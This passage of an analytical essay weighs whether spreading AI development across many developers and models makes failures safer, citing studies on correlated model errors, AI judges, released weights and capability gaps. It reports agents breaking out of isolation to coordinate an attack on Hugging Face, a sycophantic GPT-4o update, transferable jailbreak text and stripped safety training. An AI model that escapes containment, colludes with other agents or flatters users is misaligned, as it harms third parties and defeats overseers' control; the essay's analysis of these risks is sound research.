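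The voting rules fit the third condition poorly. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, just enough to pass a major decision together with the United States. No group could pass anything against American opposition. MacAskill accepts this because he assumes the project would need the United States and that it would not join with less influence. The shared weights and shutdown switches might still restrain an American government, but only if its partners dared to use them.

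MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it down. He now thinks it more likely that automated research will speed up AI only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. Either development would weaken the case for a monopoly.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in November 2026 under a pseudonym, suggests why people who fear dictatorship can disagree about a joint project. It estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure rests largely on the author's intuition. One of the two most likely routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which a strong joint project might prevent. The other is an elected leader teaming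 up with a leading AI company, which a joint project might make easier. Routes in which only company leaders take control add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would first have to get past its own government.

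## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

Comparing AI to printing presses, corn fields or banks is useful only if whatever made dispersal safe or dangerous there is also present in AI. In the earlier cases, whether dispersal protected a system depended largely on five conditions.

| Condition | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| The parts fail separately | Alaskan salmon met it, and American corn in 1970 did not |
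| Damage stays near where it starts | Springtails in separate groups of patches |
| Someone can undo an error | Farm reforms that China tried in a few counties first |
| Bad designs disappear before they do great harm | Animals that evolved controls on cancer |
| No unit outgrows all the others | Qin's rivals, who lost their independence when it failed |

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

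Having ten AI companies gives little more protection than having one if their models all fail on the same tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often than others, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

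Chance is a weak baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and might mislead people too. But shared errors can do harm whatever causes them. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. When 20 employers used randomly selected models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

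Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models become more alike as they improve. Accuracy complicates the comparison. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), even if their errors are independent. The researchers therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

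which is 0 for independent models. In the simplest version, two such models that agreed on 91% of questions would score 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The version in the paper also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and allows for how confident each model is. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The paper does not establish why, and it covers only multiple-choice questions.

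Later studies measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked six leading models to judge which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. By the formula for averaging harvests, *n* units with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent units.

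| Source of the answers | Average correlation of errors | Number of independent sources they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Six leading models, judging answers | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Thirty answers from different small models, estimating | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three people, forecasting | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |

The contrast between models and people in forecasting is probably exaggerated. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the figures for people come from earlier research on other questions.

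Some models do make largely unrelated errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of eight models across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated, at 0.12. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models shared few errors with weaker open-weight ones (0.07). A user can therefore gain some independence by adding a weaker model, but its lower accuracy may cancel the benefit.

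Averages over pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

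On the other 95% of problems, at least one model was right, but a user still has to know which one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A variety of models is more useful in fields such as programming, where a user can test an answer by running the code.

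The best-known claim that AI models give similar answers concerns creative writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82%, as scored by software that compares the meaning of texts. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

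*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replied that two answers to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect survived. But neither study collected answers from people, who might also have given similar answers, such as writing about rivers. Changing the instructions was also enough to make the answers more varied.

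The first condition therefore mostly fails for today's leading models, at least on test questions. It is less clear whether they share dangerous failures, such as helping an attacker. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that text designed to defeat the safeguards of small open models often also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but rarely on Claude 2. As with the corn blight, competing products that look quite different can share a weakness.

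### Can anyone contain the damage?

Many companies now run AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep each one isolated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face that Basu cites. More than 50 agents were using the channel within hours of the first message, and the attack began about three days later. The numbers are approximate, partly because METR had to rely on AI to read most of the records.

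The agents communicated through a tool that they all used for another purpose. They were nominally as separate as the groups of springtail patches, but a barrier contains damage only if it covers every link, including the ones nobody recognised. The incident also combined shared failure with contagion, because similar models with similar tasks passed ideas to one another. But one developer made all the models, so the incident is weak evidence about whether trouble would spread between rival companies' systems.

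Containment also depends on speed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that staying in control requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and that control can fail if any of these comes too late. If a fault starts in one agent and the number affected doubles every hour, a team that takes ten hours to notice and respond will face about 1,000 affected agents, while a team that takes five will face 32.

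OpenAI's planned changes cover all three steps. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the company will isolate agents more strictly, monitor their reasoning more closely, and pause some activities when it cannot quickly explain a security alert. Automatic pauses have worked in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

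However, a brake at one company may not stop a failure that arises between companies. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which rival AI systems make extra restaurant bookings to be sure of getting their users a table. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking and raising prices. Restaurants that appear full have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't eat out, although every system has done what its designers asked. The example is an argument rather than data, but it suggests that inspecting each system separately could miss the problem, just as regulators who inspected banks one at a time could miss the risk to the whole banking system.

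Software has an advantage over meadows and banks because its designers can choose most of the links. The second condition failed inside one company in July 2026, but better barriers might have held. The condition remains largely untested between companies.

### Released weights and hosted models

Whether a developer can undo an error depends on how it released the model. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. A host can also cut off individual users. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that it had closed their accounts.

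Nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are public. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies stayed in circulation. People can also remove a released model's safeguards. In 2023 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

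Developers can reduce the danger before release by filtering what a model is trained on. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The protection withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than ordinary safeguards do. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

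Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what it has already helped someone do, nor does it help if a thief has copied the weights. Whoever can withdraw a model can also misuse that power. A government that seized a developer's computers could deny the model to its opponents, but it couldn't take back weights they had already downloaded. Released weights therefore protect against errors by the centre, although nobody can correct errors in the weights themselves.

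The third condition therefore holds fairly well for hosted models and fails for released weights. This failure matters a great deal if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but little if the model is only moderately capable, because people can tolerate its faults.

### Is there time for selection?

Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve the controls on cancer. Selection among AI models could be fast, because developers replace their models every few months. This selection removes faults that users notice and dislike. For example, people quickly abandon a chatbot that writes broken code, which gives its developer a strong reason to fix it.

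Selection can also favour a fault. OpenAI later said it had trained the flattering version of GPT-4o partly on users' ratings of its answers. Users in an early trial had liked it, although some expert testers felt something was wrong. Competition for the same users could push several companies towards flattery at once.

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models, and shared mistakes weaken this check. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer. A developer that relied on such judges might fail to remove faults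 that the judges share with the models they mark.

Rare disasters are an even harder case. People will soon notice a fault that appears once in a million conversations, because they hold far more conversations than that. But suppose 1% of new models would cause a catastrophe at some point after release. Developers would have to release about 300 models without a catastrophe before they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). Ten developers who each released two models a year would take 15 years to release that many, and if the rate was 1%, they would probably have caused a catastrophe by then.

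Trivedi and colleagues note that a developer can change a model in days, while laws and working habits take months or years to catch up. They also argue that a bad arrangement can become permanent once enough people depend on it.

The fourth condition therefore holds for common, visible faults, but not for faults that would cause a catastrophe the first time they appeared. Developers have to find those through testing instead.

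### Will several developers stay close?

Several developers have stayed close to one another in capability so far. Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken one another several times. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated the lag at about a year.

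Followers have some advantages over the leader. They learn from published research and hire the leader's staff, and some train their models on the leader's outputs. Methods also improve, so a follower can reproduce last year's best model for much less than the leader spent. A 2024 study by Epoch researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months.

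But developing the most advanced models is becoming more expensive. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the cost of training them had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, if a leading model costs $100 million to train, its equivalent five years later would cost about $8 billion. Few companies can pay that much, so the number of leading developers could fall even if none of them competes unfairly. Those that remain will also depend on the same suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips.

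Automated research could break the pattern more suddenly. If a leader three months ahead used AI to do research ten times as fast, it could make two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace before its nearest rival sped up too. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that such progress could keep accelerating if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. The better software could then do enough extra research to make the next doubling come sooner. Critics reply that researchers also need chips for experiments, which software cannot produce, so shortages of computing power might slow the process.

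The fifth condition has held so far, but it will be tested hardest when AI does most of the research. People have done most of it since 2023, so the record from those years is weak evidence about whether the condition will still hold.

### Attack and defence

Even if all five conditions held, dispersal would be dangerous if a single attacker could easily do more harm than many defenders could prevent. The evidence from software is mixed. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems built by seven teams found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. But attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and defenders still have to install each repair. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had released a repair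 two months earlier.

Naam's prediction that software defenders will eventually gain the advantage is more plausible if programmers use AI to find flaws before releasing a program. An advantage in software would not address Amodei's worry about biology, so one rule about access is unlikely to suit every use of AI.

### How AI could help the centre

AI may also weaken some older arguments against central control. A company that runs 10,000 copies of one model can correct a mistake in all of them at once, whereas a ministry with 10,000 clerks has to retrain them, and some will forget or disagree. AWS gained a similar advantage from its authority over all its regions.

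The same speed can spread a new mistake. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A centre can limit this danger by trying each change on a small share of its copies first. This gives it some of the benefit of separate trials while keeping its power to correct every copy.

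Hayek's claim that a centre cannot gather local knowledge faces a more fundamental challenge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that advanced AI could weaken both obstacles he relied on, by recording knowledge that used to exist only in the minds of people on the spot and by processing far more information than any planning office could. They expect that this would make central decisions more efficient in many cases. They also expect that ownership could become more concentrated, because people have less reason to own the equipment they use when others can copy their knowledge.

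An older technology gives their argument some support. In 2004 George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied American trucking firms that had installed computers to record how drivers treated their vehicles. As the computers spread, fewer drivers owned their trucks and more worked for companies. A driver who owns a truck has a reason to take care of it, but a company that can see how its employees drive doesn't need them to own their trucks.

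Defenders of Hayek can reply that some knowledge is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that people know things they cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. This reply is weaker now that language models learn many skills from examples without anybody stating the rules, though it is stronger for work that leaves few records. A cook who judges a sauce by its smell produces no data unless someone installs a sensor. A centre also cannot collect knowledge that does not exist yet, such as whether customers would buy a kind of tinned soup that nobody has made.

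The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Workers who know that the centre will use their methods to raise targets or replace them have a reason to hide those methods. In Mao's China, officials who feared punishment sent false harvest figures, and more computing power in Beijing would not have made those figures accurate. Satellites and sensors might have exposed the false figures, but people can learn to manipulate what sensors record. Even with accurate data, the centre would still need a reason to use it for other people's benefit.

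AI can also help people make local decisions. A cannery owner with a capable model can compare suppliers, predict demand and find substitutes for tin without asking permission. Whether AI favours centralisation will therefore depend partly on whether it improves central decisions more than local ones, and nobody has yet tested this across a whole economy.
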